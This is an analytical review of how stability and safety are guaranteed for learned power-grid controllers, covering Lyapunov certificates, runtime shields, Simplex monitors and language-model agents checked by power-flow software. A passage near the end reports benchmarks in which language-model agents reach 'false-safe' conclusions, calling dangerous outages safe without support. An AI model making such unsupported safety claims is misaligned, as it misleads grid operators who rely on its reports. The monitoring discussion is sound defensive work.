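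Researchers can rarely compute exact reachable sets for a neural controller, so they enclose them in larger sets. Li and colleagues use linear bound propagation to find a box that contains every possible next state, then start the next step from that box, so the excess accumulates. When a generator swings, its angle and frequency behave like the coordinates of a rotating point. If one step rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees, the upright box that encloses the tilted square is √2 times as wide as the original. After ten such steps the box is 32 times as wide, although the true set has not grown.

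Splitting the box reduces the error, but the number of pieces again grows too fast. The New England system, a standard test grid with 39 buses and ten generators, has ten angles and ten frequencies even in its simplest dynamic model. Only differences between angles matter, which leaves 19 variables. Halving each variable's range once gives about 524,000 boxes, and halving it twice gives about 275 billion. A Lyapunov function that can be checked by algebra avoids this search, and the physics of power grids provides a candidate.

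### Energy as a Lyapunov function

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, apply the swing equation to every bus of a network:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ

Mᵢ·dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢ·ωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ·sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the voltage angle at bus i, ωᵢ the deviation of its frequency from nominal, Mᵢ its inertia and pᵢ its generation minus its demand. Dᵢ describes how generators and loads respond to frequency on their own. The last sum is the power flowing out through lossless lines. The learned part is uᵢ, the amount by which an inverter at the bus cuts its output when the frequency is high. A negative uᵢ means extra output.

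Suppose first that generation and demand balance, so that the grid can settle at nominal frequency with angles θᵢ*, and that uᵢ(0) = 0. Write θᵢⱼ for θᵢ − θⱼ. At the equilibrium, pᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ·sin θᵢⱼ*. The candidate for V is the kinetic energy of the rotors plus a potential energy for each line:

V = ½·Σᵢ Mᵢ·ωᵢ² + Σ_lines Bᵢⱼ·[cos θᵢⱼ* − cos θᵢⱼ − sin θᵢⱼ*·(θᵢⱼ − θᵢⱼ*)]

The bracketed term is the gap between the curve −cos θ and its tangent at θᵢⱼ*. The curve bends upwards between −90 and 90 degrees, so in that range the gap is never negative and V is zero only at the equilibrium.

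The kinetic part of V changes at the rate Σᵢ ωᵢ·Mᵢ·dωᵢ/dt. Putting in the swing equation and the equilibrium value of pᵢ gives

−Σᵢ Dᵢ·ωᵢ² − Σᵢ ωᵢ·uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σᵢ ωᵢ·Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ·(sin θᵢⱼ − sin θᵢⱼ*)

The potential energy of a line changes at the rate Bᵢⱼ·(sin θᵢⱼ − sin θᵢⱼ*)·(ωᵢ − ωⱼ). Adding up the lines and collecting the terms for each bus gives

+Σᵢ ωᵢ·Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ·(sin θᵢⱼ − sin θᵢⱼ*)

which cancels the last term above. Energy only moves back and forth between rotors and lines, and what remains is

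dV/dt = −Σᵢ Dᵢ·ωᵢ² − Σᵢ ωᵢ·uᵢ(ωᵢ)

If each uᵢ has the same sign as ωᵢ, no term on the right can be positive, so V cannot increase. With positive damping Dᵢ, V stops falling only when every ωᵢ is zero. If every ωᵢ stays at zero, the angles are constant and the flows are balanced, so the grid is at the equilibrium. Cui and colleagues add a small extra term to V, which lets them prove the stronger inequality dV/dt ≤ −c·V and hence exponential convergence.

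After the loss of a power station, the frequency settles at some deviation ω* below zero until secondary control acts. The same derivation works with ωᵢ − ω* in place of ωᵢ, and the controller's term becomes

−Σᵢ (ωᵢ − ω*)·(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*))

Having the right sign is no longer enough. A controller that adds a lot of power at 49.9 Hz and less at 49.8 Hz always pushes in the right direction, but it reduces its support as the frequency falls from the first value to the second. If uᵢ never decreases as the frequency rises, the two factors always have the same sign, and V again cannot increase.

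The condition on uᵢ does not depend on the inertia, the lines or the layout of the network. A controller trained on one grid therefore keeps the guarantee on another, or after a line trips, as long as the new grid has an equilibrium and starts close enough to it. Ordinary droop control also satisfies the condition, since it is a straight line through zero, and so does a battery that never responds. The certificate shows that the controller will not destabilise this model of the grid, but not how far the frequency will fall. Proving a limit such as "never below 49.2 Hz" requires a barrier function or a reachable set.

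Cui and colleagues also claim convergence from more starting states than their energy argument supports. The argument holds for starts whose total energy is below the lowest value of V at which the angle across any line reaches 90 degrees. They state that the grid converges from any start in which all connected buses are less than 90 degrees apart, however large the frequency deviations, but they do not show that the angles stay below 90 degrees. A single generator tied to a strong grid follows the same equation as a pendulum with friction, and a pendulum hanging straight down will still go over the top if pushed hard enough.

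Ordinary disturbances fall well within this limit. Suppose a 50 Hz generator's rotor stores as much energy as the generator produces in four seconds at rated output, and its line can carry at most twice that output. The energy limit allows a sudden speed deviation of about 2 Hz when the generator is idle and about 1.2 Hz when it runs at full output. A nearby short circuit that blocked its full output for 0.2 seconds would speed the rotor up by 1.25 Hz, which is slightly over the limit, so the proof would not cover it.

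### A network that cannot decrease

Since the proof needs only an increasing function through zero, Cui and colleagues build that shape into the neural network. For positive deviations its output is

q₁·ReLU(ω) + q₂·ReLU(ω − b₂) + q₃·ReLU(ω − b₃) + …

with the bends in order, 0 < b₂ < b₃ and so on. As ω grows, the units switch on one after another, and after the third bend, for example, the slope is q₁ + q₂ + q₃. Training adjusts the slopes themselves, restricted to values of zero or more, and works out each q as the difference between two neighbouring slopes. Slopes of 2, 0.5 and 3 with bends at 0, 0.1 and 0.3 give q = 2, −1.5 and 2.5. One of the weights is negative, but the function still never falls. A mirrored copy handles negative deviations.

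The last layer clips the output to the inverter's power limits. Clipping makes parts of the function flat but cannot make it decrease, so the proof still applies. The proof holds for every set of weights that training can produce, including the random initial weights. A reviewer can confirm this by looking at the slopes, without using branch and bound.

Cui and colleagues prove that the construction can approximate, as closely as a designer wishes, any bounded increasing function that passes through zero and has a bounded slope. But every controller in this family uses only the present frequency at its own bus. A controller that also used the rate of change of frequency, earlier measurements or a signal from a neighbour would need a different proof.

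Cui and colleagues tested the method on the New England system. They gave each controller 20 units and trained it on two-second simulations to minimise the largest frequency deviation at each bus plus a small penalty on control action. Because they could differentiate through the simulated grid, training took 18 minutes, compared with 70 minutes for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same increasing network.

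The learned controllers scored about 11.4% better on average than linear droop with optimised slopes. This is a modest gain, measured with the designers' own formula on starting frequency deviations of at most 0.15 Hz. In a test with a sudden increase in load, both kinds of controller let the frequency deviate about equally far, but the learned ones used much less control action.

The comparison with an unconstrained network is more important for safety. When Cui and colleagues ran that network on the simulated grid, the frequencies and angles oscillated widely, even though its training score had also settled down and might have suggested that it was ready for use. They point out that training can check only a finite number of trajectories. Each of those lasted two seconds, too short to expose every slowly growing oscillation.

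### Voltage control and the limit on steepness

Voltage control on local networks leads to a similar method with one extra condition. Suppose inverters measure voltage and adjust their reactive power in steps. In a linear model of the network, the vector of voltage deviations v then follows

v_next = v − X·u(v)

where the matrix X describes how reactive power at each bus affects the voltage at every other. If u is simply k·v, each independent pattern of voltages follows (1 − k·λ)·v, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of X. This is the overshooting battery again, and the deviations die away only if k is positive and below 2/λ_max.

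A learned voltage controller therefore has to increase, but not too steeply. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) enforces this with the same stacked ReLU units and a cap on their slope. Applying the cap 2/λ_max at every bus would be safe but restrictive, so the method optimises the caps to allow a wider range of controllers. Average cost was about 18% lower than with the best linear controller and about 5% lower than with the uniform cap. Here too, reinforcement learning without the constraint sometimes produced unstable controllers.

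Other researchers also make stability a condition of training. *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation* (2022) covers controllers that set reactive power based on local voltage. It cites *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, by Shi, Qu and colleagues, as related work.

The evidence for emergency control is weaker so far. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) uses barrier functions to train a controller that disconnects load when voltage collapses, and tests it in simulations of a 39-bus system. Training with a barrier function can guide a controller towards safe behaviour, but the function is a certificate only if someone proves that its inequality holds for every state in the region.

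### Training a controller and its certificate together

Many systems have no convenient energy function, and a designer may want a controller that the increasing shape rules out. Researchers then train two networks at once, one for the controller and one for V. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe a complete procedure:

1. Estimate the system's equations from recorded data, assuming that they combine functions from a known list.
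2. Train V to resemble a simple bowl, β·‖x‖², so that it starts with a plausible shape.
3. Train both networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V is not positive enough or does not fall fast enough.
4. Search for states that break either condition, add them to the training data, and repeat until the search finds none.
5. Ask a solver, dReal, to prove that no such state exists anywhere outside a small ball around the equilibrium. If the solver finds a possible violation, return to step 3.
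6. Inside the ball, approximate the system by a linear one and prove stability with a quadratic Lyapunov function.

The last two steps split the proof because interval methods cannot complete it alone. V and its rate of change are both zero at the equilibrium, so any interval enclosing their values nearby also contains zero, and the solver can never confirm a strict inequality there.

Hu and colleagues leave a gap in step 6 of an otherwise formal proof. The linear approximation is safe only if the system's curvature inside the ball stays below some bound. They estimate that bound by taking the largest curvature at densely spaced sample points, which can be lower than the true maximum. A rigorous interval bound would close the gap.

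α,β-CROWN can take over the solver's role. It works on boxes, but the region in which a controller succeeds usually has curved edges, and requiring V to fall throughout a box often fails even when the controller is sound. Li and colleagues therefore check a weaker statement for every x in the box:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x_next is in the box

If this holds, and V is positive away from the equilibrium, every trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there and converges to the equilibrium. The same approach covers bounded disturbances. Suppose V falls by at least 10% at each step and a disturbance adds at most 0.05. If V starts at or below 0.5, it never exceeds 0.5, because its next value is at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5.

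Li and colleagues also criticise training on counterexamples alone because it can produce networks that are hard to verify. They instead add the verifier's bounds to the training loss, much as Giraud and colleagues did for OPF surrogates, and split any box where the bounds stay too loose. For a model of a quadrotor drone, verification was five times faster than after counterexample training.

Joint training is more flexible than stability by construction. The verifier accepts sines, products and most common network layers, so the model can include line losses or a more detailed generator. But the proof covers only one set of weights on one modelled system, so retraining requires another verification. System size is a harder obstacle. Li and colleagues' examples are small systems, such as an oscillator with two variables, and none is a power grid.

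### One energy function for many grids

Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, try to overcome the size limit by learning an energy function that works on grids of any size. They analyse stability but do not train a controller. The function sums the outputs of nine small networks, one for each kind of part, such as a generator bus, a line or a pair of load buses. Every grid uses the same nine networks, some of which learn a correction to the textbook energy term. On a five-bus example, the learned function certified a larger stable region than the textbook one.

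The evidence for the function becomes weaker as the grids grow:

| Grids | Evidence that the energy does not increase |
|---|---|
| 6 to 15 buses at first, 20 layouts of each size | A solver's check over the whole range of states and parameters |
| 50 to 99 buses at first, one layout of each size | Samples |
| 200 buses or more, 100 layouts kept out of training | 100 million samples for each layout |
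| 5, 14, 39 and 118 buses | 1,000 simulated short circuits for each system |

Only the first row contains proofs, and even there the solver tolerates a very small increase near an equilibrium. Han and colleagues argue that success on many small grids, together with clean samples from medium ones, means a rigorous guarantee for the medium grids "can be almost assured", but no theorem supports this step. By the 3/n rule, 100 million clean samples show with 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 3 in 100 million of the cases the samples were drawn from. A fault could still drive a grid into one of those violating states.

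In the same work, Han and colleagues trained a separate stability condition for microgrids, small local networks fed by inverters. The version trained on a 4-bus microgrid made no mistakes there, but on a 123-bus microgrid only 7% of the settings it accepted were stable. The version trained on 123 buses worked on all three test networks, and it remained valid in 40 of 42 cases when they removed single buses from the largest one. The energy function was trained on many more layouts and may well generalise better, but an operator who needs N-1 security cannot ignore two failures in 42.

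### The assumptions one by one

**Lossless lines.** The terms in the energy proof cancel only if all the power that enters one end of a line leaves at the other. Resistance adds a term in cos θᵢⱼ that has the same sign at both ends, and the resulting flows are not the slopes of any potential energy function. Ignoring resistance causes little error on high-voltage transmission lines, where resistance is low, but it matters more on local networks, where many batteries connect. The energy function that Han and colleagues learned also ignores losses, but their microgrid condition includes resistance.

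**The proof assumes no delay.** In the simplest model, with one machine and no other damping, a response delayed by τ seconds gives dx/dt = −a·x(t − τ), where x is the frequency deviation. This is stable only if a·τ is below π/2. If every plant provides 5% droop and the rotors store four seconds of rated output, a is 2.5 per second and the grid is stable only for delays below 0.63 seconds. A controller ten times as steep reduces that limit to 0.063 seconds, and halving the stored energy halves both limits. With delay, an increasing function is therefore no longer safe at every slope, though a designer could cap the slope, as in voltage control.

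Cui and colleagues' proof omits the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency, which respond with some lag, although their simulations include them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Voltage Stability Control* (2022), which tests a learned controller on a model of the Nordic grid, lists the delay between a command and its effect as future work.

The assumption of **no saturation** is the easiest to drop. The proof still holds for the clipped network, and Hu and colleagues also build limits on control action into their controller. But a battery with limited energy can run out in the middle of an event and stop adding power, whatever the frequency. The remaining response still increases with frequency, so the proof applies again, but to a lower equilibrium frequency that may be below the level at which relays disconnect customers.

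**Simple generator models.** The proof models each generator with two variables and includes its governor in Dᵢ, which assumes that steam or water responds instantly. Real governors take seconds to respond, and this lag can cause oscillations. Cui and colleagues simulated sixth-order generators with turbines and governors, and the learned controllers remained stable. This is evidence that the simple model's conclusion holds for this grid and for disturbances of the sizes they tried, but the theorem does not cover the detailed model.

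**Inverters.** Cui and colleagues' model holds every voltage at its nominal value, so it cannot represent a voltage-control instability like the one at Hornsea. It also gives every controlled bus some inertia, so it fits less well as spinning generators retire. Han and colleagues' microgrid condition represents inverters better because it lets voltages vary and includes the filtering of inverter measurements, but it covers only small disturbances and relies on sampling.

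The microgrid condition is also very cautious. On the 123-bus network it recognised about 16% of the stable settings, so a designer who relied on it would reject the rest. An earlier condition derived by hand recognised under 7%. (Han and colleagues define the figure in their table as the share missed, but their discussion and training curve fit only if it is the share recognised.)

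## Checking each action while the system runs

The proofs so far either restrict the shape of a neural network or cover one set of weights on a small system. A designer can avoid both restrictions by leaving the network unverified and verifying a smaller component between it and the equipment. On a grid, this component usually has to check each command before it takes effect. A proof about the component does not depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after the network is retrained.

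### Three ways to overrule a controller

Suppose a town draws 90 MW through a line limited to 100 MW, and a learned controller runs a battery in the town. Power is cheap, so the controller proposes charging at 30 MW, which would put 120 MW on the line.

A *shield* blocks the proposal. It uses a model of the grid to predict the line's loading, detects the overload and sends the battery a different command that passes the check, such as staying idle. It then checks the controller's new proposal in the next cycle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) also describes a version that gives the controller a list of acceptable actions to choose from, which here would include any charging rate up to 10 MW. Both versions also work during training.

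A *filter* makes the smallest correction that removes the problem. With u for the charging power, it solves

minimise (u − 30)² subject to 90 + u ≤ 100

and charges the battery at 10 MW. This is the projection that can repair an OPF surrogate's answer, repeated in every control cycle. In fast control, the constraint is often the inequality that defines a barrier function.

The *Simplex* design switches to a different controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes its parts as an unverified high-performance controller, a simple, verifiable backup, and a monitor. In each cycle, the monitor reads the state and the proposed command. If the command could lead to a state from which the backup cannot recover, the monitor discards it and gives the backup control of the battery, possibly for many cycles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out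 that the backup need not offer the same functions as the learned controller. A backup for this battery could ignore prices and only keep the line within its limit.

### A safe action now and another one later

The next state may be within every limit and still leave no way to stay there. Suppose the town's battery holds 50 MWh, out of a capacity of 80, and can deliver up to 40 MW. Demand is 90 MW this hour and will be 120 MW for the two hours after that. This time the price is high, and the controller proposes discharging at 30 MW. A check that looks one hour ahead raises no objection in the first hour or the second:

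| Hour | Demand (MW) | Battery supplies (MW) | Line carries (MW) | Left in battery (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

In the third hour the battery is empty and cannot prevent the overload. The mistake came two hours earlier, when the line was at 60% of its limit. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before anything abnormal happens.

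Working backwards gives the right check. The battery needs 20 MWh at the start of the third hour and 40 MWh at the start of the second, so in the first hour it may discharge at no more than 10 MW. In general, the check needs a set W of states that meets two conditions. Every state in W is within the limits, and for every state x in W there is an action a such that

f(x, a, w) is in W for every disturbance w

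where f gives the next state. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system in W, and it never runs out of them. To find the largest such set, a program starts with all states that are within the limits, deletes those from which every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete.

The disturbances included in w determine how cautious the shield is. If demand could reach 130 MW in both later hours, the battery would need 60 MWh by the end of the first hour. The shield would then permit only charging at the full 10 MW, however high the price. If demand could reach 140 MW, W would not contain the present state, and no shield could give a guarantee.

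Computing W is practical for one battery but not for a transmission grid. A grid with 59 lines has 2⁵⁹ patterns of lines in and out of service, nearly 6 × 10¹⁷, before counting levels of demand. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce such problems by using a coarse model that keeps only what matters for safety, but someone has to build that model and make sure it covers every possible danger. Without such a model, a designer can simulate each proposed action one step ahead, but this doesn't guarantee that a safe action will still exist afterwards.

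### A shield on a simulated transmission grid

Researchers mostly test learned controllers for switching and redispatch in the Grid2Op simulator, which the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions also use. At each step the controller receives the loading of every line, the generators' outputs, the demands and the switch positions. It picks an action, such as disconnecting a line or changing a generator's output, and the simulator solves the AC power flow. Overloads can cause cascading failures, and the episode ends early if the grid collapses. Malik (2026) writes in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* that controllers from this research perform strongly in normal conditions but often fail after rare faults or on unfamiliar grids.

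Malik's remedy is a two-level controller. A trained policy proposes an action, and a shield simulates it one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. To separate the effects of the policy and the shield, Malik compares four variants: a flat policy with no shield, a shield with a simple or random policy behind it, the two-level controller without its shield, and the full design. Episodes last at most 200 steps. A peak loading of 1 means the most heavily loaded line reached its limit.

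| Test | Controller | Average steps | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid, normal | Flat policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| | Flat policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| 14-bus grid, line outage | Flat policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Flat policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two levels with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
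| Larger grid, no retraining | Flat policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two levels, no shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two levels with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield helped the flat policy on the small grid, lengthening the average episode from 164 to 188 steps in normal conditions and from 50 to 158 after an outage. But the results contradict Malik's claim that the shield makes safety a "runtime invariant", independent of the quality of the policy. An invariant would hold for random actions too, yet random actions behind the shield lasted only about half an episode on average. With the flat policy in normal conditions, at least two of the 30 shielded episodes must have ended early, because a single failure could not have pulled the average down to 187.6. After an outage, the average peak loading was 14% above the limit that the shield was supposed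 to enforce.

The design explains how this can happen. In the main text, the shield replaces a rejected action with the most similar safe one. In the appendix, it replaces the action with doing nothing, and Malik describes no check that doing nothing is safe. The controller in the appendix can only do nothing or disconnect a line. In the triangle of three lines from the N-1 example, losing the direct line put 90 MW on the other two, which are rated at 80 MW. Doing nothing leaves them overloaded, and disconnecting either one cuts off the customers at bus 3. No permitted action is safe, so the condition for a guarantee fails as soon as the fault occurs.

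The full design survived every outage test, but its shield intervened only five times in 20 episodes, so the policy was probably the main reason for that success. Malik gives no result for the two-level controller without its shield in those tests, which would have shown how much the shield contributed. It is also unclear what the controller without its shield consists of, because in the appendix the lower level is the shield itself.

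Results on the larger grid are even less informative, since all four variants survived every episode, including the flat policy with no shield. This does show that policies trained on 14 buses can run on a different grid without immediate failure. But a test that every controller passes cannot show that a shield is needed. (Malik describes this grid as having 118 buses and 59 lines, and both figures cannot be right, because connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.)

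Twenty episodes without a collapse are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. All the tests used one simulator as both the shield's model and the grid, so the predictions had none of the errors that a model of a real grid would have. Malik acknowledges that the shield simulates only one step and suggests looking several steps ahead, particularly for overloads that spread with a delay. The paper still contains a note telling its author to insert two figures, which suggests it was not carefully reviewed. The study is reasonable evidence that a one-step veto prevents many failures in simulation, but it provides no evidence that the veto is guaranteed to prevent them.

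### Simplex in a microgrid

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a real guarantee, but for a much smaller system, a microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the voltage of the solar inverter, and an ordinary droop controller is the backup. The specification requires one component of the inverter's output voltage to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV.

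The proof concerns only the backup. Damare and colleagues compute a barrier function h that is positive only in states from which the droop controller can keep the voltage within its limits, and they call such states recoverable. Every 3.2 milliseconds the monitor predicts the value of h one control period η ahead, assuming that the network's command takes effect:

ĥ = h + η·h′ + η²·h″/2 + …

Here h′ and h″ are the first and second rates of change of h under that command. The monitor switches to the backup in either of two cases:

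- ĥ − λ ≤ 0, where λ is the largest error that the approximation can have
- some variable is so close to the edge of the range for which λ is valid that it could leave that range within one period.

If neither case applies, the next state is recoverable. If either does, the backup takes over while the current state is still recoverable. A microgrid that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays within its limits, whatever action the network outputs. Like Malik's shield, this monitor looks only one step ahead. It succeeds because it checks that the next state is within limits and that the backup could keep the microgrid within them from there. For the town's battery, the equivalent check would be whether 40 MWh will remain at the end of the first hour.

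Before returning control to the network, the monitor also waits until h is large enough, relative to how fast it is changing, that it will probably stay positive for several more periods. The proof does not depend on this heuristic, because the monitor keeps checking every command after the network returns. But switching back and forth can make a system unstable even when each controller alone would keep it stable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which applies the design to vehicles, therefore requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum time.

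Damare and colleagues tested the design in a detailed power-system simulator used in industry. To see how early the monitor acts, they replaced the network with a controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after an average of 127.4 control periods, and without it the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. The monitor was not very cautious, since it let the faulty controller run until about 9 milliseconds before the violation would have occurred.

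The trained network settled the voltage in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on the equipment connected, while the droop controller took 102 to 116. The monitor never intervened in those runs. The researchers then searched 100,000 starting states for small changes to the network's inputs that would make it fail, and found five to eight for each set of equipment. All of them caused violations when the network ran alone, and the monitor prevented every one. Random testing would probably have missed failures this rare, which shows why a runtime check is useful.

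The guarantee still has gaps. Damare and colleagues calculate λ with MATLAB's fmincon, a standard optimisation routine that can stop at a local maximum. If the true maximum is higher, the monitor may switch too late. The theorem also assumes a model without noise, and the battery is not allowed to change from discharging to charging during a run. Each run lasted 10 seconds.

Simplex suits primary response and local voltage control because droop control is already a simple, well-understood backup for both. Redispatch has no such backup, because the safe response to a line trip depends on the whole network. A backup that could always find that response would be about as complex as the learned controller.

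### Language models with a power-flow check

Several research groups now let language models propose grid actions or studies and use a conventional power-flow program to check them. The program does not use any information about how the model produced its proposal, just as a shield does not use a policy's weights.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory that answers engineers' questions about optimal power flow and N-1 security. A language model decides which calculation to run, and a solver runs it. The software then checks that the solver converged, that power balances to within a small tolerance, and that the operating limits hold. Every language model tested succeeded every time on a 118-bus test system. Because the solver did the optimising, this shows only that the models can call a solver reliably, which is not enough to show that they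 could run a grid.

Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, go further and let the model choose actions. Its decision cycle has five steps:

1. A program lists the voltages outside their limits, the overloaded lines and the disconnected buses.
2. The language model proposes a plan made up of switching, battery use and, as a last resort, cuts in demand.
3. The software applies the plan to a copy of the network and solves the power flow.
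4. If violations remain, or new ones have appeared, the model has to plan again, and the software undoes any plan that did not improve matters.
5. Once no violations remain, the system accepts the plan and writes an explanation.

Four of the six models resolved every test case, on networks of up to 69 buses. The two smallest resolved 63% and 44%. These rates measure usefulness more than safety, because a rejected plan changes only the copy of the grid. But a grid already in violation stays that way while the model tries again, and average run times ranged from under 6 seconds to over 16. The researchers have not yet compared the plans with those of a conventional optimiser, so it is unknown whether the language model adds anything.

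Language models do much worse without a check and a second attempt. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports a baseline in which a model had one attempt to repair a faulty network. The model fully repaired 23% of the 30-bus cases and none of the 14-bus or 57-bus cases.

Even when a power-flow program confirms every number in an agent's report, the conclusion can be wrong because the agent chose the wrong tool for the question. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate system from GridMind, assesses whether new plants or loads can connect to a grid. In a test of 50 scenarios, it chose the right tool 84% of the time.

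*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built to measure how often agents reach "false-safe" conclusions, which are unsupported claims that a dangerous case is safe. The agent has to find the 20 most severe double line outages on a 39-bus grid, but it may simulate only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. A separate program, hidden from the agent, simulates all the pairs and gives credit only for those the agent both simulated and reported.

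GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models, found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. A simple rule that picks the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%, and random choice found 8%. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by redispatching, although they had a tool for it. Newer models may well do better, but any agent that checks only a sample of cases can miss a dangerous outage, because the power-flow program can only reject what the agent submits to it.

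This benchmark uses the simplified DC equations, which leave out voltage and reactive power. An agent could pass it and still miss an overvoltage like the one that began the Iberian collapse. The AC equations would reveal the overvoltage, but they too describe only the state in which the grid settles, so they cannot show whether generators lose synchronism before it does.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on studies of that kind, which need simulations over time. In one task, the agent had to repair an unstable model of a solar plant by changing only four control settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten attempts, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. In the other task, agents ranked ten short circuits by severity, simulated the worst three and tested remedies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 completed this every time, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B,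 never did. An attempt counted as complete if the agent finished every stage within the rules, even if its ranking was wrong.

The rule about four settings is itself a useful safeguard. Software can enforce a list of permitted changes without a model of the grid, so the safeguard does not depend on the accuracy of a simulation. A hard cap on a battery's output has the same advantage.

### What runtime checks cost

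The most obvious drawback is reduced performance. While the droop controller controls the microgrid, the voltage takes about 35 milliseconds longer to settle. In Malik's outage tests, the shield overrode the flat policy about once every seven steps, so much of the time the system was not following the strategy learned in training. Malik's appendix also sets the limit at 98% of each line's rating, which leaves 2% of its capacity unused. On a congested grid, operators would have to pay for redispatch to keep that margin.

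Cautious checks also reject actions that would have been safe. A monitor that calculates the recoverable states as it runs can account for current conditions, but it needs more computing power. One that uses a region calculated in advance is fast, but the region must be valid in all conditions and is therefore smaller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), which tests a Simplex design on a driving task, describes this trade-off. As a compromise, it does most of the analysis in advance and adapts the region to current conditions at run time.

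The computing time available varies widely between grid tasks. An N-1 security check needs a separate power flow calculation for each listed loss. If one calculation takes 10 milliseconds and the list has 1,000 losses, checking one action takes 10 seconds on one processor. That is acceptable for redispatch but far too slow for primary response. Damare and colleagues could check a command every 3.2 milliseconds only because their test evaluates a polynomial with at most 92 terms.

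False vetoes may also undermine operators' trust. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is unsafe, and a shield catches every unsafe action but also rejects 1% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it then makes about 11 vetoes, of which 10 are mistaken. An operator who looks into them may start to override the shield, even though it misses no unsafe actions. Reducing false vetoes to one in 10,000 safe actions would make about 90% of the vetoes correct.

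None of these experiments measured how operators respond to vetoes. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers power and communication networks, lists inadequate human oversight and limited runtime monitoring among the gaps in every field. Operators could also trust a shield too much. If it stopped working, or checked line loading when the problem was rising voltage, it would give no warning, like the alarm program that stalled in Ohio in 2003.

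## Guarantees for many controllers acting at once

A shield for one large battery needs a model of the grid and time to check each command. Car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries rarely have either. There will soon be millions of these devices, with many different owners, and few have a fast link to anyone who monitors the whole network. According to *SAGEflex*, a University of Oxford project description, dispatching them centrally is infeasible because of the computing and communication required. Each device therefore has to act mostly on what it can measure locally.

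Verifying all the controllers together is no more practical. If 1,000 homes each have a learned controller with four inputs that differ from home to home, halving the range of every input once divides the joint input space into 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ boxes, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

### How small devices add up

A typical home charger draws 7 kW, so its software can change demand by at most that much. But if 1 million chargers switch together, they change demand by 7 GW. On a 50 Hz grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the frequency would change at 50 × 7 / (2 × 150), or about 1.2 Hz per second, and would leave the ±0.5 Hz band in less than half a second.

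This can happen even when every charger works correctly. Suppose they all stop charging when the frequency falls to 49.8 Hz, which is a sensible rule for a single charger. When a 1 GW plant trips, they remove 7 GW of demand, leaving a 6 GW surplus, and the frequency rises at about 1 Hz per second. If they restart as soon as it is back above 49.8 Hz, the cycle begins again.

Designers can spread the response out. If the chargers' thresholds are evenly spaced between 49.8 and 49.5 Hz, the chargers offset the lost gigawatt at about 49.76 Hz, when a seventh of them have stopped. Alternatively, each charger can stop with a probability of 1/7. The expected reduction is then 1 GW, and if the choices are independent, its standard deviation is only 2.4 MW. If a software fault gives every charger the same random number, the expected reduction is still 1 GW, but the actual reduction is 7 GW one time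 in seven and zero otherwise.

Controllers can also meet a limit on average while exceeding it at particular times. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) describes controllers trained to keep average total consumption below a threshold in a district of buildings with solar panels and batteries. A district that draws 50 kW half the time and 150 kW the other half meets an average limit of 100 kW, but overloads a 100 kW transformer whenever it draws 150 kW.

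### Proving each part under assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces one large proof with many small ones. Each part of the system has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) credit the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli.

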